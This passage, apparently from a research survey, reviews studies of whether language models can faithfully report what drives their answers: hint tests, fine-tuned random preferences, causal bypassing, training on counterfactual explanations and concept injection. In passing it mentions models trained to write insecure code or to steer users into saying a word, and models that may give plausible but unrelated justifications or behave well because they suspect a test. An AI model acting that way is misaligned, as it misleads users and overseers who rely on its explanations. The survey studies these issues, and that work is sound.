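Whether a model gives its answer or its explanation first could also matter, and Mayne and colleagues varied this order randomly. A model that explains first can base its answer on what it has just written. If it tends to write similar reasoning about similar cases, its explanation of one case will help predict its answer to a similar one, even if it can't report on any process that it hasn't put into words.

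Reasoning models may have a further advantage, because they can reread their chain of thought when they explain an answer. Mayne and colleagues reply that the Gemma 3 models, which do not write a chain of thought, also explained themselves better than other models did. GPT-5.2 kept its advantage when the researchers turned its reasoning off. Chains of thought therefore can't be the whole explanation, but neither check rules out the possibility that the advantage comes from stable opinions about what matters.

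### Random variation and the effect of asking

Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that existing measures of faithfulness suit language models, partly because the same model can give different answers to the same question. To estimate how much this affects their own measure, Mayne and colleagues had two models answer the questions repeatedly, then calculated the gain for an imaginary predictor that always chose the model's most common answer. That gain was 78 per cent for Qwen3-32B and 91 per cent for Gemma 3 27B, compared with real gains of 36 and 35 per cent. Random variation therefore rules out perfect prediction but accounts for less than half of the shortfall from it.

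Testing an explanation against a single answer can also make an honest explanation look useless. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 wrote that it had chosen arbitrarily. If that was true, the explanation was faithful, but a single answer to the second case couldn't confirm it. Mayne and colleagues suggest asking the tested model repeatedly and comparing how often it gives each answer with the predictor's forecast. The same change would improve the hint test, because researchers could measure how much a hint shifts the answers instead of relying on one changed answer.

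Asking for an explanation can also change the answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which such requests affected models' accuracy, and argue that an explanation can be faithful only if the decision is made separately from it. The tests in this section partly avoid this problem because both conditions include the same request. Chua and Evans asked for step-by-step reasoning with and without the hint, so the request alone can't explain why the hint changed an answer.

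But the results then apply to models that have to explain themselves. A bank might have a model decide thousands of applications and ask it for an explanation only when a customer complains. If the bank reruns the application with a request for reasons, the model may decide differently. If the bank asks about the original decision instead, the request can't change that decision, but the model may give a plausible justification that had nothing to do with it. Before relying on either kind of explanation, the bank could run a sample of applications both ways to see how often the decisions differ and which explanations better predict the decisions the model makes when nobody asks for reasons.

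## Whether language models can report preferences learned from examples

A model can often explain its answers plausibly, and even correctly, using only common sense, so a correct explanation doesn't show that the model can report what drove its answers. Researchers can avoid this problem by using example choices to teach a model preferences that nobody would guess, then asking the model to describe them.

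### Models that describe their own traits

Betley, Bao and colleagues did this with broad traits in *Tell me about yourself* (2025). They fine-tuned models on choices that always favoured one kind of option, such as a gamble over a smaller guaranteed sum. The examples did not label either option as risky. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a typical result, in which a model answered "Risk-seeking" when asked how it chose between lotteries.

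Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of these experiments with models of 9 to 32 billion parameters. A model that had learned to write insecure code described this habit correctly in about 85 per cent of its answers to questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" Another model, which had learned to steer users into saying "ring", identified this goal in about two thirds of its answers.

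These self-descriptions may have a simple cause. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found that fine-tuning on risky or safe choices mostly adds nearly the same pattern of numbers to a model's activations, whatever the input. In a model trained on safe choices, the words this pattern favoured most included "cautious" and "lowering". Adding such a pattern without fine-tuning also changed how the model described itself. Wang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning strengthens a representation of risk that the model already has and uses for many purposes. The model would then pick gambles and also call itself risky, without having to examine how it chooses.

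*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* presents this finding as evidence that the self-descriptions come partly from introspection, but a general push towards the idea of risk would explain the self-descriptions equally well. Bozoukov and colleagues also found that the patterns for risk and for insecure code were almost unrelated, and that neither had much effect on descriptions of the other trait, so their models had apparently learned to describe particular traits rather than themselves in general.

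### A hundred characters with random tastes

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, asked models for numbers instead of a one-word trait. They fine-tuned two 2024 models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, to choose on behalf of 100 characters. For example, Macbeth chose between flats and Thor between refrigerators. Each character's options always differed on the same five cues, and the character had a random weight from −100 to 100 on each.

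The researchers put all the cues on a common scale by dividing each difference by the cue's full range. Suppose Macbeth has a weight of −60 on floor area and 90 on ceiling height. Flat A is larger than flat B by half the range of floor areas, and its ceiling is higher by a fifth of the range of ceiling heights. If the flats are otherwise equal, A's score minus B's is −30 + 18 = −12, so Macbeth picks B.

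The models learned from 50 choices by each character and never saw the weights. They then made 50 new choices for each character, and the researchers used logistic regression to estimate the weights behind them. The estimated weights correlated with the weights the researchers intended at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. In separate conversations, the models saw more pairs of options and reported how heavily they weighted each cue, without choosing an option. The researchers averaged ten of these reports for each character.

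The random weights kept the models from relying on common sense, and the separate conversations meant they could not reread their choices. As a check, the researchers asked the models without fine-tuning for their weights. These reports correlated at only 0.10 and −0.01 with the fine-tuned models' revealed weights.

The fine-tuned models' reports correlated with their revealed weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Both correlations are well above chance, but even the higher one means that the reports account for only about 29 per cent of the variation in the weights.

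Plunkett and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The training included no reports about the test characters, so the models could not have been repeating numbers from it.

The training also improved reports about preferences that the researchers had not taught, such as those the models used when choosing for 100 new characters (for example, Jean Valjean buying cereal). Training on reports raised the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. These results are weaker evidence of privileged access than those for fine-tuned preferences, because common sense could have guided both the choices and the reports.

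The training may also have taught the models how to answer the question. Asking "how heavily" a cue counted suggests a positive number, but the scale required a negative one if the cue counted against an option. A model that reported 80 for price, meaning that price mattered a lot, would have the sign wrong even if it had accurate information about its preference for cheap refrigerators. Examples of correct reports could fix such mistakes without giving the model new information about itself. If the training worked this way, the correlations before training understated how much information the models had about their preferences.

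### Comparing the models with people

Plunkett and colleagues describe the trained models as about as accurate as people. They give the highest known correlation for people as about 0.80, from the study of people choosing homes. However, that figure averages the correlations calculated separately for each person, whereas each model's figure is a single correlation over all 500 weights, five for each of 100 characters.

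The two methods can give very different answers. Suppose there are only two characters and three cues:

| Character | Revealed weights | Reported weights |
|---|---|---|
| Macbeth | 100, 50, 0 | 10, 5, 0 |
| Thor | 10, 5, 0 | 100, 50, 0 |

The correlation is 1 within each character but −0.25 across all six weights. The reports rank each character's cues perfectly but wrongly imply that Thor has the stronger preferences.

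Morris and colleagues also estimated a single relationship between reported and revealed weights across everyone in each study. This standardised slope is more comparable to the measure used for the models, though not identical to it. It was 0.65 and 0.74 in the two studies of homes and 0.52 in the study of films. Excluding people who relied on a single cue lowered it to 0.44, 0.58 and 0.43. By this measure, the models did about as well as people before any training on reports, and matched or exceeded the best human result afterwards.

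The tasks still differed in ways that could favour either side. People had to report nine cues, compared with five for the models. The people chose for themselves, and nobody had shown them examples of correct reports. The figures for models and people are in roughly the same range, but because of these differences they can't show which group knows more about its own choices.

### Two lessons from the same examples

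Fine-tuning may have changed how a model chooses for Macbeth and, separately, what it says about him. Similarly, an assistant might learn to shop for a client by studying his past purchases, and also write "dislikes large flats" in a notebook. The note would be accurate, but it would stay the same if the assistant's habits later changed. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that their models' reports might work like this, and Betley and colleagues raised the same possibility about theirs.

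Morris and Plunkett, in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, call the problem *causal bypassing* because the training produces an accurate report that doesn't depend on the process it describes. They argue that this matters for safety because training can't supply a stored description for every situation, and a report that depends on the process itself is more likely to stay accurate in an unfamiliar one.

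The notebook explanation is especially plausible because the models were playing characters. "Macbeth dislikes large flats" is a fact about Macbeth, and language models learn many facts about characters from text. The researchers have since found similar results when models chose without playing a character, but a model could store a fact about itself in the same way.

Singh and colleagues also qualify the claim of privileged access. Like the people choosing homes, the model has an advantage over only some observers, here those who are limited to one conversation and can't collect many of its choices.

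Bypassing does happen in a simpler setting. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models to report internal numbers, such as a single activation at a particular word in a text. The reports correlated strongly with the real values on new texts. When the researchers replaced the activation with a different value while the model was running, some reports followed the new value, with correlations as high as 0.86 for activations in an early layer near the question. Reports for late layers and words further from the question were no better than chance, because those models had learned to estimate the number from other information that usually accompanies it.

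When Tang and colleagues included replaced values in the training, the reports followed the real cause much more closely and became more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text. Researchers can't easily apply the same test to Macbeth's preferences about flats, because they know of no single number inside the model to replace.

### Choices before reports

Atkinson and colleagues looked for the source of such reports inside Qwen3 models, whose parameters are public. They fine-tuned *adapters*, small sets of extra parameters added to a model's layers, and left the original parameters unchanged. The training data contained choices by 100 characters but no reports. They calculated each correlation separately for every character and averaged the results, as Morris and colleagues did with people.

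Models of all five sizes, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, learned to choose well. Before fine-tuning, all but the smallest had also reported their preferences with better-than-chance accuracy, probably because common sense guided both their choices and their reports. Fine-tuning replaced these preferences with random ones, and only the largest model's reports began to regain accuracy.

With better training settings, the largest model's reports eventually became accurate, but long after its choices:

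| Training steps | Correlation of revealed with intended weights | Correlation of reported with revealed weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The model could apply Macbeth's tastes well before it could state them. Each step used 32 choices, so it had seen about 320 choices per character at the earlier point and 960 at the later one.

The researchers picked the settings from 15 random combinations, based on how well the model chose and reported after 2,000 steps. Although they never trained it to report, they selected the settings partly for good reports, so 0.83 is probably better than a typical result.

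The early version may also have had more information about its preferences than its reports showed. When the model wrote out its reasoning first, its reports stayed fairly faithful throughout the training. Perhaps it generated some hypothetical choices and worked out the weights from them, which would be an inference from its own behaviour, something the separate conversations were meant to prevent. This check used a single training run.

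### Where the network stores a preference

The largest Qwen3 model has 64 layers. If information about Macbeth's tastes enters at layer 50, it can still affect the choice between A and B, but a process in layer 40 that helps put preferences into words can't use it. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that this is why the early reports were poor, and that they improved once the preferences were available in earlier layers.

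To test this, they removed the adapter from one layer after another, starting from either end of the network, and measured how well the choices and reports still matched the intended weights. The faithful version responded to these removals five to six layers earlier than the unfaithful one. This suggests that the faithful version stored the preferences in earlier layers, but not that storing them there made its reports faithful.

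A second experiment controlled where the model could store its preferences. The 14-billion-parameter model has 40 layers, and its reports were poor when the researchers trained all 40. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, its reports became much more faithful, and its choices still matched the intended weights with a correlation of at least 0.75.

Training fewer layers also means training fewer parameters, which might have helped by itself. To test this, the researchers trained only the later layers, and the correlations between the reports and the choices were close to zero or negative. This is good evidence that where a preference is located in the model affects whether the model can report it.

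### A test that doesn't read the report

If choices and reports draw on the same stored preference, they should depend on the same parts of the adapter. Atkinson and colleagues tested this with 32 pairs of models. In each pair, one model started from the unfaithful early version and the other from the faithful late version. Each received a small extra adapter trained on the same choices by one new character. They kept only pairs in which both models chose well but the correlation between reports and choices was below 0.3 for the early version and above 0.9 for the late one.

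They then used *attribution patching*, which in this case means gradually turning on the extra adapter and estimating how much each part of it contributes to the change in the model's output. Doing this once for choices and once for reports gives two lists of contributions, *a* and *b*. Their similarity is

Σ *aᵢbᵢ* / (√Σ *aᵢ*² × √Σ *bᵢ*²)

Suppose an adapter has three parts, which contribute 4, 1 and 0 to the choices. If they contribute 3, 2 and 0 to the reports, the cosine similarity between the two sets of contributions is 14 / √(17 × 13), or 0.94. If they instead contribute 0, 1 and 4 to the reports, the similarity is 1/17, or 0.06.

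The average similarity was 0.34 for the faithful models and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.36 for the difference. Reports depended most on layer 38 in both groups. Choices also depended most on layer 38 in the faithful models, but on layer 49 in the unfaithful ones.

Because these contributions are only estimates, the researchers also tested them directly. They turned on only the parts of the adapter that mattered most for one task, then measured how much of the adapter's effect this restored on the other. The unfaithful models needed 8 to 12 times as many parts as the faithful ones to restore the same share.

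These results count against the simplest notebook explanation, in which the model stores its description of Macbeth separately from whatever makes his choices. They are evidence of grounding in the sense that the choices and reports share a cause. But that cause could be a stored entry, such as "floor area: −60". If a later layer doubled the effect of floor area on the choices, the model might still report −60, because its report would depend on the stored preference and not on how it finally weighed the cues.

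All the faithful models in this comparison came from the late version and all the unfaithful ones from the early version, so the score may partly reflect other effects of the longer training. Atkinson and colleagues addressed this by comparing characters within the early version, which reported some characters' preferences much better than others. Similarity was higher for the characters whose preferences it reported more faithfully, but the correlation was only 0.20, with a confidence interval that barely excluded zero.

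The two groups' scores overlap, so the test can't reliably judge a single model. Some faithful models scored low, and Atkinson and colleagues suggest that these might be "correct confabulators", which give accurate reports without grounding. The test's main advantage is that nobody has to understand the report, which could be in code or an unknown language. But the researchers could validate the test only because they knew the right answers, and they don't know whether it would work for reports that nobody can check.

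### Reports that contradict the choices

The Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters chose well, but their reports ended up negatively correlated with their choices. A model that picked small flats for Macbeth would tend to say that he wanted large ones. The reports were therefore a worse guide to the choices than random guesses, which would give a correlation of about zero. Ignorance of the preferences alone would not explain this.

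Atkinson and colleagues have no firm explanation for the reversed reports. The 14-billion-parameter model's reports were also reversed in some runs that trained only its later layers. They therefore speculate that preferences stored in a network's later layers can lead to reversed reports, and that the smaller models have only such preferences.

The researchers repeated part of the work on two Gemma 4 models. Among 15 training runs, only runs with the larger, 31-billion-parameter model combined good choices with faithful reports. In the other runs with good choices, the correlation between reports and choices was no higher than 0.3. Reports either improved along with the choices or stayed poor, so the long delay may be specific to Qwen3. But the faithful Gemma model also stored its preferences in early layers, which gives the location-based explanation some support from a second model family.

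All these experiments on weights used five cues whose effects add up. When cues interact, even a perfect list of weights would describe a model's decisions poorly. It would be more useful to ask the model about individual decisions, for example by asking a bank's model whether it would have approved a particular applicant if their income had been higher.

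## Training language models to say what would change their answers

If a bank asks its model whether a higher income would have changed a decision, the bank can check the answer by raising the income on the application and running the model again. Researchers can therefore produce thousands of such questions with correct answers and fine-tune a model on them.

The bank wouldn't need a trained model just for this, since it could always run the second application. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the same is true of their version of the task. They hope that a model trained on questions with checkable answers will also be accurate on questions that are hard to check, such as whether it behaved well because it suspected it was being tested.

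### From counterfactual tests to training examples

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) built their training examples much as other researchers build hint tests. They added a line such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions and recorded which option Qwen3-8B chose with and without the hint. They then fine-tuned a copy of Qwen3-8B to say whether removing the hint would change the answer, and what the answer would be without it. The hint changed the answer in about half the examples, so a model could not score well by always giving the same reply.

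Before this training, Qwen3-8B said that the answer would change only 8.6 per cent of the time and got the whole reply right 8.9 per cent of the time. After training, it got 83.4 per cent of replies right.

However, the fine-tuned copy was explaining the original model, which Li and colleagues left unchanged. A bank could keep the original for decisions and use the copy for explanations. But the copy is strictly a different model, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, and its own answers may have changed during training. To find out whether it can explain its own answers, researchers have to compare its explanations with the answers it gives after training.

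### Explanations that match present behaviour

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Introspective Coupling*. They trained Qwen3-8B separately on three tasks, two of which use a system prompt (an instruction that comes before the rest of the conversation).

| Task | Cue | What the cue may change |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | A line such as "Hint: A" | The option the model picks |
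| Stories from Reddit about personal conflicts | A system prompt that presents the story as somebody's Reddit post | Whether the model blames the writer |
| Harmful and harmless requests | A system prompt that gives the user a role | Whether the model refuses |

Training minimised the average of

*L* = −log *p*(correct explanation) + *λ* × KL(original answers ‖ current answers)

The first term is small when the model gives the correct explanation a high probability. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from those of the original model, and *λ* sets the weight of this divergence in the total. Suppose the model gives the correct explanation a probability of 0.8. The first term is then about 0.22. If the original model chose A with a probability of 0.7 and B with 0.3, and the model now gives each 0.5, the divergence is 0.7 log(0.7/0.5)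 + 0.3 log(0.3/0.5), or about 0.08. With *λ* at 1, the total is about 0.3.

All the "correct" explanations described the original model, and the researchers never updated them, even though the model's answers changed a little during training despite the second term. For example, the original model might choose A with the hint and B without it, while the trained model chooses B both times. A trained model that had only learned to describe the original would report that removing the hint changes the answer, whereas one that described its own current behaviour would report that the answer stays the same.

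On new examples where the old and present behaviour differed, the explanations matched the present behaviour 79 per cent of the time for multiple-choice questions, 82 per cent for the Reddit stories and 63 per cent for refusals. Across all the multiple-choice questions, the explanations matched the present behaviour about 88 per cent of the time and the old behaviour 78.5 per cent. The gap is smaller there because the two behaviours usually agree.

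Guo and colleagues call this *introspective coupling*. They use "introspection" for explanations that match a model's own behaviour, a looser sense than one that also requires grounding.

The new behaviour might simply have been easier to explain. To check, the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen3-8B on the first model's new answers and the explanations that fitted them. The copy explained the first model correctly 78.5 per cent of the time, no better than the first model had explained the original. The copy's own answers had also changed, and its explanations matched those answers better than they matched the first model's. So the first model did have an advantage in explaining itself, but perhaps partly because the copy tended to explain its own behaviour instead of the first model's.

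### How explanation training changes the answers

Training a model to explain its answers can change those answers a great deal. Guo and colleagues repeated the multiple-choice training without the second term. Eventually, the model matched the original model's answers both with and without the hint on only about 54 per cent of questions, compared with 86 per cent with the term. Almost all the early change was in the answers to questions with hints, so learning to describe the effect of hints had altered how the model responded to them.

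If a bank trains its model to say whether an applicant's religion would change a decision, the training itself can make the model's explanations wrong, so the bank has to repeat the counterfactual test afterwards. The bank may also struggle to collect useful examples. Religion may change only a few decisions in a hundred, so a model could learn to answer "no change" every time. Guo and colleagues describe the same difficulty with harmful requests, which a model may refuse whatever the user's role.

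Without the second term, the model's explanations also matched the original model's behaviour better than its own. Even a *λ* of 0.005 reversed this. One plausible reason is that the model can learn the task in two ways. It could work out what it would answer in each case and compare the answers, or it could learn separate rules about when the original model changes its answer. Comparing its own answers gives the right explanation for most training examples as long as its behaviour stays close to the original model's. If its behaviour drifts far away, this method often gives the wrong explanation, and training will favour the separate rules.

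Another experiment supports this account. At every step of training, Guo and colleagues rewrote the explanations so that a chosen share matched the model's current behaviour and the rest were wrong. The model learned to explain itself when at least 70 per cent matched. At 60 per cent or less, its explanations were poor by either standard. The model's behaviour drifted about the same distance from the original whatever the share, so the difference came from how well the training explanations matched the model's current behaviour, not from how close the model stayed to its starting point.

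This account is incomplete, though. In another experiment, Qwen3-8B learned from explanations of a different model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which agreed with its own in only 53 per cent of cases. It still explained itself better than it explained Llama, though its accuracy fell from 88 to 69 per cent. This result is hard to reconcile with a simple threshold of 70 per cent. Guo and colleagues also found evidence against their hypothesis when they varied the learning rate, and they think other factors are involved.

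### Whether answers and explanations share a cause

If a model explains itself by working out what it would answer, interfering with the answer should also affect the explanation. Guo and colleagues tested this with *activation patching*, copying activations from one run of a network into another. They paired questions that had the same hint but different explanations, because removing the hint would change the answer to only one of them. They copied activations between the two questions' runs, one layer and one text position at a time.

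For each copy, they measured how far the output moved:

(output after copying − output before) / (output of the other run − output before)

The result is 0 if copying has no effect and 1 if it fully reproduces the other run's output. They did this once while the model was answering and once while it was explaining. Copies that changed the answer usually changed the explanation too, with a correlation of 0.89 across layers and positions. The correlation was 0.53 in the model trained without the second term.

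Some correlation is expected because the model reads the same question for both tasks. This probably explains the correlation of 0.53, since that model's explanations did not follow its behaviour. The rise to 0.89 is better evidence of grounding, and it is consistent with the overlap that Atkinson and colleagues found between choices and faithful reports. It is not conclusive, because the activations at one position carry many kinds of information, and the answer and the explanation could depend on different parts of them.

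### New behaviour without new explanations

If a model's explanations depend on its behaviour, they should remain accurate when that behaviour changes. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Looking Inward*. They trained GPT-4o to predict simple properties of its own answers, such as the first word or second letter, then fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers from another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without further training in prediction. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, GPT-4o's predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 per cent.

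Guo and colleagues obtained much higher accuracy with nonsense questions about invented subjects. While Qwen3-8B was learning to explain its answers to real questions, they also taught it answers to nonsense ones, without explanations. When they asked what it would answer to these nonsense questions without the hint, its explanations were right 90.5 per cent of the time, and 79.8 per cent of the time for nonsense questions it had never seen. A version of the model that had not learned answers to any nonsense questions could predict these answers only at chance.

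This counts against causal bypassing, because the model had no separate descriptions of the nonsense answers to learn. The model must have used what it had learned about answering the questions, though it could have retrieved the answers without running the whole process that normally produces them.

The explanations also tracked changes in behaviour caused by less artificial training data. In separate runs, Guo and colleagues mixed in ordinary chatbot conversations, warm and empathetic dialogue that makes models more likely to agree with users, general web text, or examples of refusals. Each addition changed the model's behaviour, and each time its explanations matched the new behaviour better than the old. The researchers suggest that developers could use such explanations to notice unintended effects of training. But each model had learned to answer questions about only one kind of cue,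 so a developer would have to know what to ask about.

### Causes found in ordinary prompts

A model that can discuss planted hints may still be unable to report what influences it in ordinary use. Karvonen and colleagues therefore built CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), a system that looks for influences that nobody planted. It runs a model many times on each of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users. A second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, picks out odd behaviour, edits the prompt in several ways and checks which edits make the behaviour more or less common. Another model then reviews the evidence.

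In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a program that calls randomNum(10, 2), which returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min", and Gemma gave a wrong range, such as 2 to 9, in 26 of 30 responses. When the system renamed the inputs "a" and "b", Gemma made the error in only one of 30 responses. Gemma had apparently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

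Karvonen and colleagues turned each investigation into yes-or-no questions about particular edits. The right answer was "yes" if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points and "no" if it changed it by at most 15. The edits in the "no" questions were not obviously irrelevant, because they came from ideas the investigating model had chosen to test.

They trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 of these questions and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on about 40,000. Claude investigated the small model, which cost roughly $26,000. The small model might therefore have learned partly by copying a more capable one. The large model investigated itself, which avoids this problem.

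Both models became much better at answering questions from new investigations. The improvement extended to conversations from Petri, an automated tool that probes models for risky behaviour, although these conversations were unlike the training prompts. The models also improved at saying whether a hint had changed their answer, which the training had not targeted. According to Karvonen and colleagues, earlier training of this kind had generalised only narrowly, for example from one wording of a hint to another.

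The hint result has a weakness. In every test case, the model's answer agreed with the hint, so the model only had to say whether it would have given the same answer without the hint. A capable model usually answers correctly without help, so it could often succeed by checking whether the hint was correct, without knowing anything about its own response to hints. Some researchers avoid this by using only questions that the model gets wrong, but Karvonen and colleagues found too few of these for the large model. They also tested judgements of Reddit stories, which have no official answer, but there a model could use a similar shortcut by judging which verdict seems most natural.

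The trained models also did no better than Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same conversations without special training. On new investigations, their AUC for telling true claims from false ones was within 0.03 of Opus's. Training clearly taught the models to predict the effects of edits, but these scores are no evidence that they used information unavailable to a careful reader.

### Asking why instead of whether

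A yes-or-no question names a possible cause, but someone who wants to know why a model wrote a bad answer often has none in mind. Karvonen and colleagues therefore also trained models to explain their behaviour in their own words, which worked less well. In the hint test, the large model's accuracy at identifying when the hint had mattered rose from 0.59 to 0.68, but the small model did not improve.

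On new investigations, the researchers checked whether the explanations helped other models predict the effects of edits. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they often made confident, specific claims that were wrong. Open-ended explanation is harder, since almost anything in a prompt could be a cause. The training material was also less reliable. The researchers had measured the effect of every edit, but they expected many of the written explanations to be partly wrong or incomplete.

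Success with hints may also be weak evidence about explanations in general. In *Counterfactual simulation training for chain-of-thought faithfulness* (2026), Peter Hase and Christopher Potts trained models to acknowledge a cue in their chains of thought only when it mattered. Karvonen and colleagues report that the method improved results by 35 percentage points with hints but by only 2 on more general benchmark questions.

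*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) compares learning to predict a cue's effect with learning to mention the cue. In one example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and a model has to say whether Jordan wants to be helpful or to take the credit. The researchers insert the word "secretly" into the story. A faithful explanation should mention that word only if it changed the model's answer.

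They scored models by the correlation between whether an inserted word changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. Suppose 100 inserted words change the answer and 100 don't. If the explanations mention 75 of the words that changed the answer and 25 of those that didn't, the correlation is 0.5. A model whose explanations mentioned every inserted word, or none, would score zero.

Fine-tuning on yes-or-no examples taught Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B to predict which words had changed their answers, with correlations of 0.54 and 0.55. Yet when these models explained an answer, they rarely mentioned the words that mattered. Cheah and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to reward an explanation only if it mentioned a word that had mattered or left out one that hadn't. The correlations for explanations reached 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen. A model can therefore learn to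 answer direct questions about a word's influence without learning to mention that word in its explanations, which takes separate training.

The method worked less well on kinds of cue not used in training. After learning to mention inserted words, Llama scored 0.18 when the cue was a user's opinion. Qwen showed no such transfer, and training on opinions did not help either model with inserted words. The paper gives identical scores for both training methods on users' opinions, which may be a copying error, so the results for inserted words are more reliable. The reward also made explanations shorter, especially when they did not mention the word, so a reader might learn whether that word mattered but less about what else influenced the answer.

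Cheah and colleagues used the original model's answers to determine which words mattered, and did not measure how much those answers changed during training. Experiments by Guo and colleagues suggest that this could matter a great deal. Some explanations may have correctly described the original model but not the trained one.

### Comparing a model with an outsider

A model trained on thousands of examples of its own behaviour may predict itself well because it learned from those examples, as an outside observer could. To test whether models have privileged access to information about themselves, Binder and colleagues trained two models on the same facts about one of them, then had both predict that model's behaviour on new prompts. Morris and colleagues similarly paid observers to watch other people choose homes, but the models, unlike the observers, also receive the correct answers during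 training.

Llama 3.1 70B correctly predicted properties of its own answers 48.5 per cent of the time. GPT-4o, a more capable model trained on the same number of examples about Llama, correctly predicted them 31.8 per cent of the time. Giving GPT-4o more examples did not close the gap. GPT-4o was also better at predicting its own answers than Llama was at predicting them, with 49.4 per cent correct compared with 36.6 per cent.

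Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate their own answers. Asked for the second letter of the word it would add after "Near the summits of Mount", a model could internally produce "Fuji" and read off "u". This would also explain why the models failed to predict properties of long responses, such as the main character's name in a story they would write, since a network can compute its next word in one pass but not a whole story.

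The advantage disappeared when the models had to predict whether pressure from a user, such as "Are you sure?", would change an answer. Li and colleagues later found a large advantage for hints, while Karvonen and colleagues found none for edits to ordinary prompts.

| Study | What the models predicted | Model predicting itself | Other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | Properties of Llama's short answers | 48.5% | 31.8% |
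| Binder and colleagues | Whether pressure would change Llama's answer | 74.5% | 76.5% |
| Li and colleagues | Whether Qwen's answer would change without the hint, and to what | 83.4% | 58.1% |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Whether an edit would change Qwen's or Llama's behaviour | About the same | About the same |

The two 2026 studies disagree even though they used almost the same models. Both compared Qwen3-8B with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, but Karvonen and colleagues used a Llama trained to follow instructions, while Li and colleagues used one without that training. The untrained version may have been a weaker outsider, but the tasks also differed in several ways that could matter more.

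Li and colleagues required the models to name the answer that Qwen would give without the hint. Qwen could do this by answering the question itself, whereas Llama had to guess what Qwen would say, including its mistakes. Qwen also did better at predicting only whether its answer would change, with an F1 score of 87.0 out of 100 against Llama's 70.5. But knowing its own answer would help with this too, because following a hint towards A changes nothing if Qwen would choose A anyway. Qwen may therefore have had privileged access to its own answer but not to how strongly the hint influenced it.

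This doesn't fully explain why Llama 70B had no advantage in predicting its response to pressure. Perhaps access to its own first answer helps a model less when it has to predict whether it will change that answer. GPT-4o may also have been able to predict which questions were hard enough to make Llama change its answer. Binder and colleagues did not test these possibilities.

Karvonen and colleagues also gave the outsider more information than Li and colleagues did. Both models saw the original response before predicting the effect of an edit, while Li and colleagues' models received only the question and the hint. The original responses were also usually much longer than a single letter. If a model's advantage comes from simulating its next word, it should have little advantage in predicting changes to a long response that both models can already read.

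The choice of cases may have helped the outsider as well. The investigating model, also an outside model, found every cause by reading the prompt and trying edits, so causes that only the model itself could have known about were unlikely to enter the data. Karvonen and colleagues also filtered out unstable effects and unclear causes from their evaluation questions. They say that their main conclusions hold without these filters, but dropping the filters doesn't remove the bias in how the investigating model found the cases.

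Differences in training method are a less likely explanation. Karvonen and colleagues trained small adapters instead of changing every parameter, but Binder and colleagues also used adapters for Llama 70B and found a clear advantage in predicting short answers.

A copy of Qwen3-8B trained to explain another model ended up explaining itself better. Llama might likewise have mixed its own behaviour into its predictions about Qwen. If so, part of Qwen's advantage would come from this interference rather than from information it had about itself. More training might reduce the interference, though extra examples did not help GPT-4o predict Llama 70B.

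Researchers could settle much of this by giving the same two models the same hints and changing one feature of the task at a time. They could ask only whether the answer would change, show both models the original answer, or use questions that require long responses. They could also show Llama how Qwen answered with and without other hints. If Qwen's advantage then vanished, it would seem to have come from knowing those answers. If the advantage remained, that would be stronger evidence that Qwen has information about how hints affect it.

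In one study, descriptions of a model's activations did not help an outsider predict how edits to a prompt would change the model's behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 three tools that describe activations in words, then asked it to predict the effects of edits on Gemma 3 27B. Its AUC was 0.814 without the tools and between 0.808 and 0.812 with them. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. For one tool, the descriptions Claude received included an explicit statement that the edited part caused the behaviour in only 3 of 479 cases where the edit changed the behaviour. The activations may still contain the connection in a form that these tools miss, so the result doesn't show that Gemma itself lacks access to it.

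## What language models can report about their internal states

A model's activations may contain the connection between a cue and an answer even if the model can't put it into words. To find out which internal states a model can report, researchers need to know what those states are. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, created the states himself by adding chosen activation patterns to running models. He then asked the models whether they noticed anything.

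### Concept injection

The method, *concept injection*, starts by finding a pattern for a concept such as bread. The researcher gives the model the request "Tell me about bread", records its activations just before it replies, and subtracts the average activations for the same request about other words. The result is a list of numbers, *v*, that roughly represents bread. In an unrelated conversation, a program then replaces the activations *h* in one layer with

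*h* + *αv*

where *α* sets the strength. If three of the activations are 2, 5 and 1, and the pattern for bread is 0, 4 and −1, an injection at strength 2 changes them to 2, 13 and −1.

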